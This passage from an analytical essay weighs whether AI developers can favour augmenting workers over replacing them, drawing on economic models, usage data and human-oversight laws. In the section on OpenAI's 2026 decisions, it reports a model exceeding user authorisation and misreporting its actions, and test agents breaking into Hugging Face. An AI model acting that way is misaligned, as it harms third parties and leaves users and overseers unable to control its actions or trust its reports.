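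One reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process speeds up when only some of its steps get faster. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time, even infinitely fast AI can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. Gwern gives the example of a trading system in which a human supervisor causes half the delay. Better software can at most double the system's speed.

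The pressure to remove the person grows as AI improves. Suppose an AI system spends ten minutes on a task and a person then spends one minute checking it. Removing the person would save about 9% of the time. If a new version of the AI does its part in one minute, removing the person would save half the time.

Gwern also describes how "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers, has changed. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players mainly picked from moves their programs suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mostly by preparing openings. This fits the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, in which a person and an AI together usually did worse than the AI alone if the AI was better at the task.

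Chess and trading are unusually favourable to Gwern's argument, since a program can determine who won a chess game and a trader can lose money in a fraction of a second. A driver waiting for an insurance payment will hardly notice if a claims handler takes another ten minutes. Employers have less to gain from speed in work like this, though replacing the handler would still save their wages.

Gwern also argues that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can choose to only give advice. This is true of their capabilities if the agent knows when to hold back, but an agent that misjudges this can delete a database that a tool could only recommend deleting. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

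Researchers who warn about gradual disempowerment agree with much of this. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to be at a serious competitive disadvantage, and perhaps unable to compete at all. They point out that a firm can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, while training a person takes years. Employers also have to follow minimum wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions for people, but not for AI.

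Kulveit and colleagues differ from Mechanize mainly in regarding the likely result as a catastrophe. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it. They also expect firms that resist competitive pressure to lose out to firms that do not, which suggests that any plan relying on the goodwill of individual developers would struggle.

### Drago's reply

The most detailed answer to Mechanize is *Technocalvinism* by Luke Drago, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*. Drago compares Mechanize's argument to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. He thinks such a belief attracts people because it frees them from blame for technologies they help to build. Both sides have a commercial interest in the debate. Mechanize was recruiting engineers when it published its essay, and Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which develops AI models for individual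 users.

Drago disputes the claim that societies all develop the same technologies in the same order. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. The Maya built a paved road more than 60 miles long but had no carts. A lack of draught animals can't be the whole explanation, he argues, since people could have pushed wheelbarrows. Romans made concrete so durable that later builders could not match it for nearly two millennia.

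Such cases undermine the idea that people always adopt a useful technology once they have it, but they are less helpful for predicting what will happen with AI. The Aztecs' neighbours had no carts either, so nobody lost a market or a war for lack of them, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. Drago anticipates the reply that useful technologies eventually spread, and objects that no evidence could refute it. He is right that a developer can learn little about the next ten years from a prediction without a date.

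Renewable energy is Drago's best example. Mechanize treats energy as a field where societies had a choice because good substitutes existed. Drago replies that fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, until people deliberately created one. Governments subsidised wind and solar power, investors funded them and engineers improved them for years before they could compete on cost. He wants the same effort put into AI that augments people. But the example supports public policy better than it supports restraint by developers, because coal companies did not bring about the change by selling less coal.

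Drago also thinks that a small number of researchers could affect which kind of AI comes first. He says Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, was refused, and reportedly had to add another $500 million. If talent is that scarce, investors can't just hire replacements for everyone who prefers to work on something else. But the offer also shows how much money is available to change a researcher's mind, and the scarcity may end if OpenAI succeeds in building its automated researcher.

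Drago argues that believers in inevitability act as if they were wrong, because they recruit for a cause that they say will succeed regardless. This is unfair to Mechanize, whose founders say that the outcome is fixed but that people can still hasten it. His stronger argument is that the AI industry grew out of choices that did not maximise profit at the time. Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and donors pledged a billion dollars to OpenAI when it was a non-profit. These choices at least affected when the technology arrived.

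Drago's final argument is that as companies automate jobs, people will want products that help them stay employable, just as fast food helped create a market for weight-loss drugs. Individuals outnumber the companies that want to automate their staff, so a developer of assistants could get feedback from more customers and improve its products faster. Drago expects costs to fall as production grows, as they did for solar panels.

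### The weakness of the reply in the long run

The comparison with solar panels has a problem because customers have to pay the person who uses an AI assistant, even if developers make the AI itself cheaper.

Suppose a translator earns $30 an hour and produces three pages an hour with an AI assistant that costs $6 an hour. An AI agent can translate a page on its own for $15. The cost of both products then falls by 90%.

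| | Cost per page before | Cost per page after |
|---|---|---|
| Translator with assistant | $12.00 | $10.20 |
| Agent alone | $15.00 | $1.50 |

Translation with the assistant starts out cheaper than with the agent and ends up nearly seven times as expensive, even though the assistant's own cost fell just as fast. To match the agent, the translator would have to produce more than 20 pages an hour, accept much lower pay, or do something customers would pay extra for. Better assistants could help the translator work faster or offer that something extra, but cheaper ones could do little to close the gap.

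Drago's market for staying employable also depends on people having money to spend. He acknowledges in a footnote that the market would become much less attractive if consumers' purchasing power collapsed. In an article that Drago quotes, Barnett guessed that there is about a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence level within 20 years. If that happened, many of the people who most needed Drago's products would be unable to buy them.

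Drago wants developers to start now because he thinks augmentation could become too expensive to revive if companies automate enough jobs first, as he thinks happened to nuclear power. He says people could stay competitive "for a long time" if developers exploit the weaknesses of autonomous AI, but those weaknesses will shrink as AI improves. He says augmentation might last forever, but leaves that case to people who hope to merge human bodies with technology, a view he does not share. In the longer term, he places his hopes in products that tie people to the income from AI, and he says he can't guarantee that his approach will work.

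Drago therefore gives good reasons to think that developers' choices can affect the next several years, while assistants still have an advantage. He doesn't show that people would remain competitive once agents can do the whole job well and cheaply. Mechanize doesn't show when that will happen, and its argument gives developers little guidance until it does.

### Why markets might favour replacement

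Both sides of the disagreement so far assume that if replacement wins in the market, it wins because it is more useful. Acemoglu and colleagues question this, arguing that firms buy and build too much automation even when judged by overall productivity. If they are right, better incentives could shift the mix toward augmentation.

Workers who are hard to replace can often earn more than they could elsewhere. Economists call the difference a rent. A firm may automate a job to stop paying the rent, even if using a machine is a wasteful way to do the work.

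Suppose a technician earns $50 an hour at a firm that depends on her knowledge, but could earn only $35 elsewhere. A machine can do the same work for $42 an hour. If the firm uses the machine, it saves $8 an hour, and the technician loses $15 an hour when she takes the other job. Together they are $7 an hour worse off, because the machine uses $42 of resources to free a worker whose time is worth $35 elsewhere.

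Acemoglu and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms aim automation at tasks with high rents. If so, market demand for replacement is strongest in jobs where workers have the most bargaining power and where being needed gives them the most influence. Managers in conflict with a union have a similar reason to prefer automation, because a tool that makes the staff more valuable also makes a strike more expensive.

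Developers have their own reasons to keep building what they already build. A company that sells automation software has engineers, salespeople and customers for it, and may see a product for workers as a threat to its main business. Start-ups often follow the same path because they want such companies to buy their products or acquire them. This is path dependence, in which early choices make later alternatives more costly. Acemoglu and colleagues add that workers themselves sometimes resist tools that require them to learn new skills.

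They also consider simpler explanations. Pro-worker tools may be technically difficult or less profitable, or developers may have overlooked a good opportunity, in which case the market should eventually correct the mistake. They doubt that these explanations are sufficient.

Gans argues that economists should identify what the market fails to price before they recommend promoting one kind of AI, and he thinks the paper skips this essential step. Economists could justify action on fossil fuels because nobody paid for the pollution. Gans finds no equally clear account of what biases AI development, and he dismisses the paper's policy proposals as things its authors would want anyway.

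The second complaint goes too far. Acemoglu and colleagues say the American tax code taxes firms much more heavily for hiring people than for investing in algorithms, and they propose evening this out. They also connect antitrust enforcement to the influence dominant companies have over start-ups. But Gans is right about the larger gap. Acemoglu and colleagues describe several things that could bias the market without measuring how much any of them affects AI. A developer can't tell from their account whether its customers prefer replacement because of a tax advantage, which a government could remove, or because replacement does the work better.

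### A model of too much automation

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives a more precise answer to Gans. In its model, firms fail to account for the loss of customers. People who lose their jobs spend less, and most of the lost sales belong to other firms.

The model has *N* identical firms in one industry. Replacing a worker saves a firm *s*, the wage minus the cost of the AI. It also reduces spending on the industry's products by *ℓ*, which depends on how much of their income workers spend there and how much of their lost pay they recover. Since the firms share the market equally, the firm that replaces the worker bears only *ℓ*/*N* of this loss. Each additional task is also harder to automate than the last, at a rate given by *k*. The firm stops when the next task would no longer pay, so it automates a share of its work equal to

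(*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) ÷ *k*.

If the firms could decide together, they would count the whole loss and choose (*s* − *ℓ*) ÷ *k*. This is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*) ÷ *k* less than each firm chooses when they decide separately.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with AI that costs 30% of a wage, displaced workers who recover 30% of their income, and workers who spend half their income on the industry's products. With the wage set to 1, *s* is 0.70 and *ℓ* is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. If *k* is 1, the results are as follows:

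| Number of firms | Share of work they automate | Share that would maximise their joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 35% |
| 7 | 65% | 35% |
| Very many | 70% | 35% |

More competition leads to more automation, and both workers and owners end up worse off than if firms had automated less. Firms that foresee this still automate, because automating is each firm's best choice whatever the others do.

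Promises not to automate would not help either. Suppose instead that there are ten firms, AI is free to integrate but costs 70% of a wage, and *ℓ* is still 0.35. If all ten automate, each saves 0.30 per task but loses 0.35 in sales, leaving it 0.05 worse off. A firm that holds back while the other nine automate saves nothing and loses 0.315. No firm wants to be the only one holding back, so such an agreement would collapse unless someone could enforce it.

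In the model, only a tax on each automated task would remove the problem completely. The tax would equal the part of the loss that falls on other firms, which is 0.30 of a wage when there are seven firms. A universal basic income would help people who lost their jobs, but would not change a firm's reasons for automating. Profit-sharing and retraining would reduce excess automation. If retraining left displaced workers earning more than before, firms would automate too little, because most of the extra spending would go to their competitors. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely, because workers in past waves of layoffs usually suffered large, lasting losses of income.

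The figures illustrate a mechanism but do not estimate its size. In most industries, workers are unlikely to spend half their income on what they produce, and insurance staff certainly don't spend that much on insurance. The model is more plausible for the economy as a whole, but then the result depends heavily on how owners use their extra profits. In the basic version, owners spend none of these profits in the industry. The paper reports that the problem survives when they spend some, though it would be smaller if they spent more.

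Even so, the model supports an important reply to Mechanize. Strong incentives to automate do not prove that firms or customers would together choose automation on that scale, and a government could change the outcome by changing the incentives. The model is much less encouraging for a single firm that wants to hold back.

### What one developer's refusal would achieve

A developer differs from the firms in that model because it sells the AI instead of deploying it. How much its refusal matters depends on what its customers would do.

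**Worked example (invented figures).** A developer has 30% of the market for replacement agents and stops selling them. If 90% of its would-be buyers switch to a competitor's agents and the rest keep their staff, total delegation to such agents falls by

30% × (1 − 0.9) = 3%.

| Buyers who switch | Fall in total delegation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 100% | 0% |

If 90% of the customers a developer turns away switch to a competitor, only one in ten keeps its staff. Mechanize in effect assumes a switching rate close to 100%, while Drago's argument depends on a much lower one. Nobody has measured the rate. It probably varies between products, since a company can replace its coding agent more easily than an agent it has spent two years connecting to its accounts.

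The share of buyers who switch may also change over time. Suppose the developer's agent is so far ahead of the competition that only 30% of buyers switch in the first six months. Competitors then catch up, and the share rises to 90%. Delegation falls by 21% for six months and by 3% after that, which averages 7.5% over two years. A leading developer can therefore affect the mix substantially, but only while it keeps its lead.

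Refusing to sell is also the most expensive option. The developer could instead keep selling its agent but change the design or default settings so that customers leave more of the work to people. If 10% of its customers switched to a competitor and the rest delegated 25% less, total delegation would fall by 30% × 0.9 × 0.25 = 6.75%. That is more than twice the effect of refusing to sell if 90% of customers switched. The evidence on defaults makes this approach more plausible than refusing to sell, though no study shows that a default could reduce delegation by a quarter.

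The effect would be larger if several developers acted together. If companies that together hold 90% of the market stopped selling replacement agents and half of their buyers found another supplier, delegation would fall by 45%. But the remaining suppliers would gain many new customers, so every company in the agreement would have a reason to leave it.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

A leading developer can hold back a more autonomous product while competing hard for customers, as OpenAI did in 2026. On 28 September it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most capable model planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI had designed the model to handle more complex tasks with less human assistance. In tests, the model sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised without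 checking back, and it did not always accurately disclose what it had done.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model was less likely to give up when a task became difficult, but this persistence came with a greater risk of unsafe or unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had to decide how much risk to accept in exchange for more persistence. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

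OpenAI had already accepted delays that summer. In July, AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August. According to Fortune (2026), the company used the pause to monitor its agents more closely and isolate its test environments better, because it had taken a week to learn of the break-in. Anthropic insisted at the time that it did not need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that the companies' different approaches could affect when each released its next models as both prepared to sell shares to the public.

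It is unclear how much this cost OpenAI. Its revenue grew by nearly half in the third quarter, but it might have grown more without the delays. OpenAI also had other agents to sell, including GPT-6.1 Sol, which it released on 29 September, the day after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It advertised Sol as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's standard price. Customers who wanted an agent for professional work could therefore stay with OpenAI, so the episode does not show how many would have switched to a competitor if they'd had no such option.

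The restraint did not last long. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. That was 17 to 47 days after the October release planned for its predecessor. OpenAI promoted the new model for complex professional projects and said it had beaten Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of multistep professional work, at a fraction of the cost.

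These events count against the strongest version of Mechanize's argument, which is that competition leaves developers no choice. They support the premise that developers can change the mix, but only for a few weeks and while a similar product is on sale.

### Restraint over safety and restraint over jobs

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did things its users had not authorised, which customers do not want. A company that wants to replace its claims handlers, for example, needs an agent that stays within its instructions and reports truthfully on its work. When OpenAI fixed those faults, it made the product better for both augmentation and replacement. By contrast, a developer that held back an agent because it worked too well without people would be withholding something customers want.

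Developers are also easier to blame for one kind of harm than the other. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, everyone knew whose agents they were, and OpenAI had to answer to the company and to the public. If an insurer dismisses 50 handlers, the decision is the insurer's, and the software may come from several suppliers. In the second case, a developer has less to fear from lawsuits or bad publicity, so it has less reason to give up revenue.

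Developers can fix some safety problems. OpenAI could set a standard, work on the model and release a new version once it met that standard. A developer worried about people losing influence has no comparable test, because no one has established how much delegation is too much. Further training would not remove the problem either, because customers are paying for the agent's ability to work without people. The developer would have to hold the agent back for as long as it wanted people to stay necessary, while its competitors caught up.

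Competitors may also find it easier to agree on safety than on protecting jobs. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called for slower AI development in September 2026, after security incidents at their companies. An agreement to stop selling labour-saving products would look more like a cartel, and could break competition law unless a government approved it. But slowing down for safety would also delay the agents that could replace the most people, giving workers and governments more time even if neither company intended this.

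## What patents, usage records and job data show

Patents, AI usage records and hiring data might show whether developers' designs affect how much work people keep, or whether customers' demand decides it. But design and demand usually change together, so their effects are hard to separate. For example, an insurer that wants to stop employing claims handlers will look for a product that works without them. If that product does the whole job, that could be because the insurer wanted it to, because the developer did, or both.

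### Patents

Patents should offer some evidence of developers' intentions, because companies often file them before they know what will sell. Constantinides and Quercia argue in *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap* (2025) that automation dominates AI patents and that collaborative work remains largely untouched. They rely on two earlier studies they wrote with colleagues, which compared patent text with task descriptions in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations.

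Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2023), in *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations*, matched each of 17,879 tasks to the most similar of 24,758 AI patents from 2015 to 2022, and counted a task as affected by AI if the match was close enough. This method can't distinguish automation from augmentation. A patent for analysing brain scans resembles part of a neurologist's job whether the software replaces the neurologist or offers a second opinion. Septiandri and colleagues expect AI to augment neurologists, software engineers and air traffic controllers. Some matches also look accidental. For example, the closest patent to machine-tool operators' task of changing their machines' programs was about recording network settings in a blockchain ledger.

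The finding about collaboration comes from Kim, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations*, who analysed 3,237 patents. They scored each one by how later patents cited it. If *a* later patents cite only the invention, *b* cite both the invention and the work it built on, and *c* cite only the earlier work, the score is

(*a* − *b*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + *c*).

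Kim and colleagues called the top quarter of patents "disruptive" and the bottom quarter "consolidating", then checked whether each group matched certain kinds of task more often than chance would predict. Consolidating patents more often matched tasks that are physical (*z* = 6.7), predictable (6.6) and done alone (4.8). Disruptive patents more often matched mental tasks (3.8). They also matched tasks done alone somewhat more often (1.8), but researchers usually want a *z*-score of about 2 before they rule out chance.

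Collaborative work therefore seems underrepresented in the patents, but this is weak evidence that the patents favour replacement. For example, an electrician working alone uses a cable stripper, but it doesn't replace the electrician. The patents Kim and colleagues analysed also date from 2015 to 2019, before the chatbots and agents that people now use at work.

Constantinides and Quercia offer several explanations for the emphasis on automation. One is that customers want to cut costs quickly. Another is that developers make little use of research on how people work with computers. Patents have cited 13.4% of publications from the main conferences in that field, compared with 25% in computer vision. Patent counts are consistent with either explanation.

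In Kim and colleagues' study, industries more exposed to disruptive patents had more unfilled jobs in 2022 (a correlation of 0.73, after the researchers excluded hotels and restaurants as an outlier). Demand from employers who couldn't find staff may have led companies to develop AI. But the patents came first, so the shortages could have prompted them only if the shortages began years before 2022.

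### What workers want

Workers rarely buy the AI products that affect their jobs, so they can want different things from the developer and the customer. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The workers rated 844 tasks that people do on computers, and 52 AI experts judged how far current systems could do them.

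Workers were fairly open to automation. For 46% of tasks, their average rating of how much they wanted AI to do the task completely was above the midpoint of the scale. In arts, design and media, this was true of only 17% of tasks. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work.

Shao and colleagues also introduced a Human Agency Scale, which describes how much a task needs a person:

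| Level | Role of person and AI |
|---|---|
| H1 | The AI handles the task alone |
| H2 | The AI needs minimal input from the person |
| H3 | Person and AI are equal partners and do better than either alone |
| H4 | The AI needs the person's input to complete the task |
| H5 | The AI cannot function without the person's continuous involvement |

The study treats H1 and H2 as automation and the other levels as augmentation. H3 was the most common choice among workers in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts considered necessary for 47.5% of tasks, and the two groups agreed on 26.9%.

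Shao and colleagues interpret the workers' answers as the level of involvement they want, but the survey asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who would happily hand over a task might still choose H4 because they doubt AI can do it. Some of the gap between workers and experts may therefore come from different beliefs about what AI can do and could close as workers gain experience with better systems.

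Start-ups seem to pay little attention to which tasks workers want to automate, rather than working against their wishes. Shao and colleagues used an AI model to match companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator with the tasks in the survey. They found that 41% of the matches involved tasks that workers did not particularly want to automate, and called this a critical mismatch. But the average number of start-ups per task did not differ significantly between the tasks workers wanted to automate and those they did not. The matching also doesn't show whether a start-up's product replaces workers or assists them.

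This could be because start-ups design for employers, who pay for most workplace software. It could also be because founders build whatever interests them, and many of the matched tasks were in software development, which founders know well. The survey has no data on what employers wanted, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

### How Anthropic classifies conversations

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports that began in February 2025, measures what people do with AI rather than what they say they want. Claude reads a large sample of anonymised conversations and assigns each to one of five patterns, if any of them fits:

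| Pattern | What the user does | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task, with little further discussion | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and gives feedback as needed | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works on a task together with Claude | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks for feedback on their own work | Augmentation |

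The first edition reported 57% augmentation and 43% automation. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) gives slightly different figures for the same period, which leave room for conversations that fit none of the patterns:

| Chat conversations | Augmentation | Automation | Directive only |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

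By February 2026 augmentation had reached 53%, according to PPC Land. People using the chat product were therefore dividing work with Claude much as they had a year earlier, although the models had become far more capable. If better AI automatically led people to hand over more work, automation should have risen.

But the totals are a poor measure of how people use Claude at work, because only 46% of chat conversations in November were for work. The rest were for coursework or personal use. Someone who asks Claude to explain a tax rule or a football result adds to the augmentation figure, even though no job is involved. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) reports that personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations between November and February, while coding continued to move from chat to more automated products. The chat figures could therefore stay steady even if programmers delegated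 much more in those products.

The August peak is also hard to interpret. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory that persists between conversations, may have encouraged collaboration by November, which would be an effect of design. However, Anthropic also switched to a newer Claude model to classify the conversations, and it had previously found that results can differ modestly between models.

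### The same model in different products

Businesses can also use Claude through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send it requests. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business uses of the API were automation, compared with about 50% of chat conversations. The API figure was still about three quarters in the November data.

The gap may reflect how people choose products as well as how a product's form affects their work. A business that wants to sort 10,000 emails overnight will choose the API because nobody has to sit and type. Anthropic's November data also show only one request and one response at a time, so if an employee revises a letter with Claude over six rounds in a company's own app, the revisions could appear as six separate commands. By February, automation in the API had fallen sharply, which PPC Land attributes to a shift in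 how workflows are classified.

The June 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) makes a better comparison by rating how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. This is different from whether the user hands over the task. Asking Claude to translate a paragraph is automation, but it leaves Claude fewer decisions than asking it to build a website.

People left more decisions to Claude in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, for 26 of the 31 kinds of output shown. The average difference was 0.37 points. About a third of it came from people using the products to make different things, and the rest from people delegating more in Claude Code when making the same thing. For example, a typical conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork, while a typical Claude Code session that produced a blog post had one human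 prompt.

Better models do not fully explain this difference. Claude Code users choose Anthropic's most capable models much more often, but even among conversations that used the mid-range Sonnet model, Claude had 0.26 points more autonomy in Claude Code. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

This is some of the most direct evidence that product form matters when capability is roughly the same, but self-selection may explain part of the difference, as in Anthropic's comparison of permission modes. People who want a blog post written for them may open Claude Code, while people who only want some help may open chat. Comparing the same people in both products would help, though a person's choice of product may also depend on whether they are in a hurry.

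In the March edition, chat users who had joined at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to work through a task with Claude and less likely to hand it over. But experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically. The products may encourage different habits, or different kinds of customers may keep using them.

### Who makes the decisions in Claude Code

People can delegate a lot of work while keeping the most important choices. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier identified the meaningful decisions in each session and labeled each one as the user's or Claude's.

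| Type of decision | Examples | Made by the user | Made by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | What to build, which approach to take, what counts as finished | About 70% | About 30% |
| Execution | Which files to change, what code to write | About 20% | About 80% |

By this measure, most sessions are augmentation in the sense that a person directs the work. The user's knowledge also matters. Each prompt led to about five actions for users Claude classified as novices at the task, compared with about 12 for experts. Novices had a verified success, such as code that passed its tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users at the intermediate level or above.

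An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce can count as an expert without having used the programming language before. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations had verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Claude Code may therefore make an accountant's expertise more valuable while making a programmer's scarcer skill easier to replace, much like the expertise-levelling tools that Acemoglu and colleagues describe.

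Some of the link between expertise and success may come from how the two were measured. Claude rated both from the same transcripts, and it judged expertise partly by whether users corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. A session that went badly for other reasons could make its user look less expert.

The 70% figure also excludes sessions that run without a user, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. People probably make the fewest decisions in these sessions. The data end in April 2026, before auto mode became the default, so they can't show whether the new default reduced the user's share of planning.

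### Employment among young workers

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analysed records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. There was no similar decline among older workers in the same occupations.

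The researchers then used the Economic Index to separate occupations in which people mainly use Claude to automate tasks from those in which they mainly use it for help. Young workers' employment fell mainly in the occupations where most use was automation. This fits the view that replacement eliminates jobs while augmentation largely doesn't, at least so far.

An update in August 2026, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. A relative gap like this doesn't mean that 19% of them were dismissed. The invented figures below all produce the same gap, starting from 100 workers in each group:

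| Peers in less exposed jobs | Young workers in the most exposed jobs | Change in the most exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81 | −19% |
| 110 | 89 | −11% |
| 125 | 101 | +1% |

AI is not the only possible cause. American interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. A change in tax rules also made software development more expensive in the short term. These changes happened at about the time ChatGPT appeared, and junior programmers were especially vulnerable to them. Companies may also have moved entry-level work abroad.

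Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tried to account for such explanations by comparing workers within the same firm and by repeating the analysis without technology companies. The pattern remained, so a general slump in technology is unlikely to explain all of it. But a firm short of money may cut its junior analysts before its junior cleaners for reasons unrelated to AI. The early timing is another reason to doubt AI's role, since few employers had reorganised work around AI in the months after ChatGPT's release.

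Experience may explain why older workers did better. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users and asked what share of their work AI could do. Estimates from people with at least 15 years' experience were about ten percentage points lower than those from people in their first year. Many respondents said AI lacked the judgement and knowledge of context that their work required. The respondents were far from typical, since only 12% were women and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics.

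The difference between automated and augmented occupations is weaker evidence about product design than it seems. The Economic Index records how people chose to use one company's AI, and those users may hand over tasks that are easy to describe and check. Employers could stop hiring junior workers for those tasks whichever product they bought.

### Hiring at Anthropic and its customers

Company data show how employment can fall without many dismissals. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of junior positions in the company's technical hiring has fallen. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that it fell from 27% to 9%. By August 2026, the AI agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour a person worked.

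Anthropic's employees have also taken on new work. Setting up, directing and supervising AI accounted for 22% of interactive AI sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn, according to Business Today. Hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement and less on technical knowledge. But Anthropic is an unusual employer because it builds the AI and has been growing fast, and it may want more senior staff for reasons unrelated to automation.

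Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* describes interviews by Anthropic's economists at 58 of the company's American customers, including law practices, dental groups and a trucking firm. Only two said that AI had fully eliminated a role and led to someone losing their job. About two thirds said they had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, nine had cut contracted work, and ten had hired more people because of AI. The sample was not representative, and customers may be reluctant to tell their supplier about dismissals.

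The interviews also suggest that customers can decide for themselves whether to automate work with AI. Of 100 internal tools that interviewees had built with AI and described in detail, 80 automated tasks that people used to do by hand, and the other 20 replaced software bought from a vendor. Anthropic sold a general product, and its customers used it to design and build the automation they wanted. A developer that offered only assistants for particular professions would have more control over such uses than one that sells a coding agent, since an office with a coding agent can build its own tools to replace human work.

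## Laws that require a human in automated decisions

Some laws require a person to make or check certain decisions, such as refusing a loan or dismissing an employee. These laws apply even to offices that build their own AI tools. They mandate augmentation, since AI may help with the decision but may not replace the person.

Of the five laws below, only the EU's AI Act regulates how developers design their products. The others place their duties mainly on deployers.

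| Law | Developer's duty | Deployer's duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | Usually none | Keep a person in significant decisions, with exceptions | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them | Assign competent people to oversee them (under Article 26) | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
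| UK data protection law, Articles 22A–22D | Usually none | Offer human review of automated decisions | In force |
| California SB 947 | None | Have a person corroborate dismissals that rely mainly on software | Applies from July 2027 |
| California SB 1120 | None | Leave medical denials to a licensed professional | In force |

### Article 22 and the "solely automated" test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

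A firm may automate the decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and obtain human intervention.

Because the rule applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated, a bank could try to avoid it by having an employee click on every refusal and claiming that a person had decided. European data protection regulators rejected this in guidance they adopted in 2018, which requires the employee to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023. Uber claimed that its staff had reviewed its decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, but the court found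 that the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

### The SCHUFA judgment

Sometimes one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that predict whether a person will repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

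The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that Article 22 applies if there is a decision, the decision is solely automated, and it affects the person significantly. The court found that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score, and that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. The score also affected the woman significantly, because a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, according to the German court that referred the dispute. Producing a score is therefore an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, even if a bank employee formally refuses the loan.

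The CJEU was concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't have the information. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so a firm can break it even if nobody complains.

According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, the first condition is the difficult one because it is less clear that a score is a decision than that SCHUFA produces it automatically, and the court relied on the German court's description of how banks use the score. The judgment doesn't set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A bank whose staff depart from the score in a fifth of cases might therefore argue that it falls outside the ruling.

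The judgment makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a person who relies heavily on a score, but its reasoning addresses cases with three parties. If an employer runs scoring software on its own staff, whether Article 22 applies still depends on whether the manager who approves the result has any real influence over it.

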